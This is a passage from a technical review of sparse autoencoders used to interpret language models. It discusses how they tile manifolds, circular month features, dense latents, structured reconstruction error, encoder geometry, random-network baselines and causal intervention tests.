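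Their theorem gives conditions for capturing a manifold that spans k dimensions: some k columns of the dictionary have to span the same space, the reconstruction error has to be small, and the coherence has to be below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k = 2, so the coherence limit is 1/3. The 12-direction dictionary exceeds this limit because its neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87. The theorem also assumes an idealised sparse decoder, so it doesn't cover the one-pass encoder of an SAE.

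To see what SAEs learn in training, Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. TopK SAEs with 512 features came closest to capturing the manifolds when they kept about four features per input. Keeping fewer spread each manifold over unrelated groups of features, and keeping more diluted the manifolds.

On Llama 3.1 8B they trained ℓ1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold they added features one at a time, choosing the most useful each time, and measured how well the chosen features reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold spans, which they interpreted as dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some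 features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that encoded the decade.

The published curve averages over all five types, so it doesn't show whether the penalty made a difference. But the circle calculation gives little reason to expect that another ρ would help, since ℓ1 and the count both favor tiling. The quantity that ρ is applied to would have to change instead. A group penalty such as ρ(√(x₁² + x₂²)) penalizes a plane once, wherever the point lies in it, so it doesn't favor tiling the circle. But using it requires knowing which features belong together, and allowing negative values or an offset.

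Features can also be grouped after training. Bhalla and colleagues estimated, for every pair of features, how strongly one's activity favours or excludes the other's after accounting for the remaining features. The resulting groups included temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Cosine similarity between decoder columns did not reveal the groups for the three manifolds on which they tested it.

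Tiling may also explain part of the disagreement between SAEs trained from different seeds. Rotating the four directions in the circle example by 45° gives an equally good dictionary, but none of the new directions has a cosine above 0.71 with any of the old ones. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. They also found that ℓ1 SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. The circle example doesn't explain that difference, because rotating the dictionary leaves the average penalty unchanged under both methods.

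### Circles made of separate features

A circle in a plot can come from several separate features instead of one circular feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, produced a circle of months from twelve separate features. Their autoencoder compresses lists of zeros and ones that record which of 10,000 common words occur in each passage of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia text. The true features are therefore known, one per word.

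January appears in passages with February and December more often than with August. The autoencoder gives similar directions to months that occur together, so that each helps to reconstruct the other. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months form a circle in their main plane of variation, and the directions of "Christmas" and "summer" point towards the months they occur with. A linear decoder can still read each month separately, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect). As the number of dimensions grows, the angles between the months' directions approach 90 degrees and the circle disappears.

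If this account holds for a language model, an SAE with one feature per month has found the right dictionary, and it is wrong to call those features a tiling. But the SAE has failed if the model instead stores the month as a single circular variable.

Circles can also form without correlation. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face, using data in which no two inputs are correlated. It still placed the numbers on circles, because it computes with the sine and cosine of an angle. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only the directions for these values and 3% when they removed only those directions. They suggest checking whether the shape matches the way the features occur together. By that test, it is unclear whether days and months form a true curve, but the case for one is stronger for quantities such as temperature, whose values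 don't divide naturally into separate words.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also treats the question as contested. It reports that researchers changed a model's answers on two tasks by replacing only the part of its activations in the plane that contains the circle of days or months. This shows the model uses the plane, but twelve correlated features lying mostly in that plane could produce the same result.

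### Features that are active on most inputs

The sine and cosine in the modular-addition network pose another problem for sparse coding. Each has a fixed direction, as the superposition hypothesis requires, but both are non-zero on nearly every input.

Language models seem to contain such features as well. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features that fire very often and found that they tend to form pairs with opposite directions. Such a pair lets an SAE with non-negative values represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. To test whether these features were artifacts of training, they removed the directions the features span from the activations and trained new SAEs. Few new dense features appeared, which suggests that density is a property of the activations. The dense features tracked the structure of the text in early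 layers, its meaning in middle layers, and the model's output in the last layers. Some of the frequent features in Anthropic's tanh SAEs may therefore have been real, even though the team couldn't interpret them.

Penalizing the count works badly for such a quantity. Suppose it is normally distributed across inputs, with mean zero and standard deviation 3. With the cut-off of about 4.5 from Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe, the pair of features fires on 14% of inputs and misses 47% of the quantity's variance, so a variable that is always present looks like two sparse features for extreme cases.

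Changing the penalty's shape only changes which dense features survive, as the comparison of ℓ1 and tanh showed. No shape is right for a quantity that is always present, because there is no reason to penalize its presence.

A better fix would be to leave a few directions unpenalised by modelling the activation vector as Ax + Bz + b, with a sparse x and a short, dense z. The columns of B would have no unique solution, because any invertible mixture of them fits equally well. Only the space they span could be identified, which is also what Sun and colleagues removed in their test.

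### Reconstruction error with structure

For the recovery theorem to apply, whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct must count as noise. This noise must be short, but it doesn't have to be random. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance leaves an error about 0.39 times as long as the activation vector, measured from the mean. If all of that error were noise, then with a constant of 4.3, the smallest value calculated earlier for TLp with p = 1, the theorem would guarantee only that the error in the recovered code is at most about 1.7 times the length of the activation vector, which is more than the error of a code of all zeros.

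Much of the error is also systematic. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the error from the activation vector. They used published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted the regressions on 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on about 97,000 others. Depending on the SAE, the regressions predicted 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variance of its squared length. Larger SAEs also made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

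Engels and colleagues checked that the regression was not mainly undoing shrinkage. Directions the SAE hasn't learned yet are a more likely source of the predictable error, since a linear map can pick out the part of an activation vector that lies along them. Dense features could also contribute. In the example with a standard deviation of 3, linear regression on the quantity predicts 47% of the error left by the threshold.

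In the middle layers, the part that the regression can't predict stayed about constant as the SAEs grew at fixed L0, while the predictable part shrank. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed their input less well and had less interpretable features than those trained on the predictable part. Both parts harmed the language model's predictions in proportion to their size. Choosing the code separately for each input with an iterative algorithm barely reduced the unpredictable part, so the one-pass encoder isn't the main cause. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more.

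A penalty closer to the ℓ0 count is unlikely to remove this remainder. The Gemma SAEs were JumpReLU models trained on the count itself, and the Llama SAEs were TopK models that kept 50 features, so neither used an ℓ1 penalty that a closer approximation could replace. More directions can reduce the predictable part of the remainder. The unpredictable part falls when L0 rises, but this may only mean that more features can approximate a shape that a small number can't fit.

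Researchers disagree about how harmful the error is. Engels and colleagues recount that in one test, replacing a model's activations with SAE reconstructions damaged its predictions more than random changes of the same length as the reconstruction error did. In later tests, the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation vector towards another. The comparison therefore depends on what kind of noise one considers ordinary in a network.

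### The geometry that each encoder assumes

An encoder may be unable to isolate a concept even when the concept's activation vectors form a neat cluster. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires when w·y + c exceeds some threshold, so it fires on one side of a hyperplane. If three concepts lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same direction, no single such feature can fire only on the middle one.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out what each encoder assumes about the data. ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary can separate concepts. TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because it always keeps the same number of features, that they all have the same number of dimensions.

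They tested the boundary assumption on clusters of points in the plane. On a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1. On a cluster that no line could separate, neither type of feature scored above 0.5. A feature would score 0.5, for example, if it fired on the whole cluster and on twice as many other points.

A test of the assumption about dimensions used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the smallest cluster, k = 8 was enough. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for the larger clusters and kept the error low for nearly all of them.

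Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder without either assumption, called SpaDE. It stores a prototype Wᵢ for each feature and computes

x = sparsemax(−γ‖y − Wᵢ‖²),

where γ is a scaling factor and sparsemax, which Wang and colleagues also use, turns the scores into non-negative values that sum to 1. A feature fires when y is close to its prototype compared with the other prototypes, so its region can have a boundary on every side. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. An ℓ1 penalty would have no effect here, since the values always sum to 1. The loss instead weights each value by the squared distance to its prototype, which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

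Changing the shape of a separable penalty by adjusting a or p moves the boundary and alters the feature values beyond it, but the boundary stays flat. With a non-negative code, TL1 would therefore have the same limit of 0.5 on the cluster that no line can separate.

SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and the evidence for it comes from settings that suit this assumption. Hindupur and colleagues studied concepts that exclude one another, such as the ten classes of an image dataset. SpaDE had the cleanest detectors on that dataset, but they used only 200 features, fewer than the image model has dimensions. In superposition, many features add up in one activation vector, and each should keep its value when another appears. SpaDE's feature values must sum to 1, so they can't do this directly, and SpaDE seems a better model of clusters than of sums. Hindupur and colleagues present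 it as an example of fitting an encoder to the data and don't claim that it is the best SAE in general.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An SAE finds sparse codes in whatever data it receives, so a sparse and readable code may reflect the text more than the network. One control is to train an SAE on a transformer whose weights are still random. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated interpretability scores do not separate these SAEs from SAEs trained on a trained transformer. To produce such a score, another language model typically writes a description of each feature, and the score measures how well the description predicts when the feature fires.

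Text is sparse before any network processes it, because most words are absent from most positions. A random network still gives different words different activation vectors, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that many properties of the input can be read linearly from such networks. A feature that fires on one word can therefore have a simple, accurate description even if the network has learned nothing.

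The complementary control randomises the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is about baselines of this kind and is relevant to the problem raised by the SAEs that scored almost as well as fully trained ones even though their directions barely moved during training.

These controls show that sparsity and a good description are not enough evidence of learned structure. The features of a trained network may still be meaningful, since it also has to represent which words it has read. But a new penalty could raise both scores just as much on a random network as on a trained one. A better way to compare penalties is therefore by the gap in scores between the two networks, with the SAE and the text held the same.

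### Causal tests

The best way to address these doubts is to change a feature and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. This test is stricter than finding a readable description of the feature, because a random network has no useful behaviour to change.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a set of such tests by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small. In the task, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Earlier work had established which properties of the sentence matter, so the researchers could build a reference dictionary directly from labelled examples. They then tested three things:

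- whether the reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour on the task;
- whether removing them destroys it;
- whether changing two features has the same effect as changing the sentence.

SAEs trained on sentences from the task came close to the reference dictionary. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, though they had also received less tuning. Sparse codes can thus contain features that a model uses, at least when the data are narrow and the relevant properties are separate categories.

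In another case from the same survey, an ordinary SAE used 593 features for a cluster around one high-variance direction. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations used two features for that cluster. Disrupting the direction on tokens after the first hardly changed the output. The ordinary SAE had lowered its squared error by describing a direction that the model barely used. No penalty on x corrects this, because the problem comes from the squared-error term of the loss.

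Many causal tests also leave the SAE's error in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a common set-up, with published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B whose L0 is close to 100. The researchers write the activation vector as the reconstruction plus the error, and keep the error fixed at its original value while they change the features. Before any change, the model therefore behaves exactly as it did without the SAEs, however poor the reconstructions are. This set-up can show that a feature has an effect, but not that the sparse code contains everything the model needs, since curved or dense structure may remain in the error.

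Bhalla and colleagues add that changing one feature can fail even when the SAE has represented a manifold well. If the feature covers only part of a curve, increasing it pushes the activation vector off the curve. Moving between the averages for two days, by contrast, kept the model's output sensible. So a failed test on one feature is weak evidence against the code as a whole. To compare penalty shapes fairly, researchers would need to change groups of features as well as single ones, and repeat the test with the error removed.
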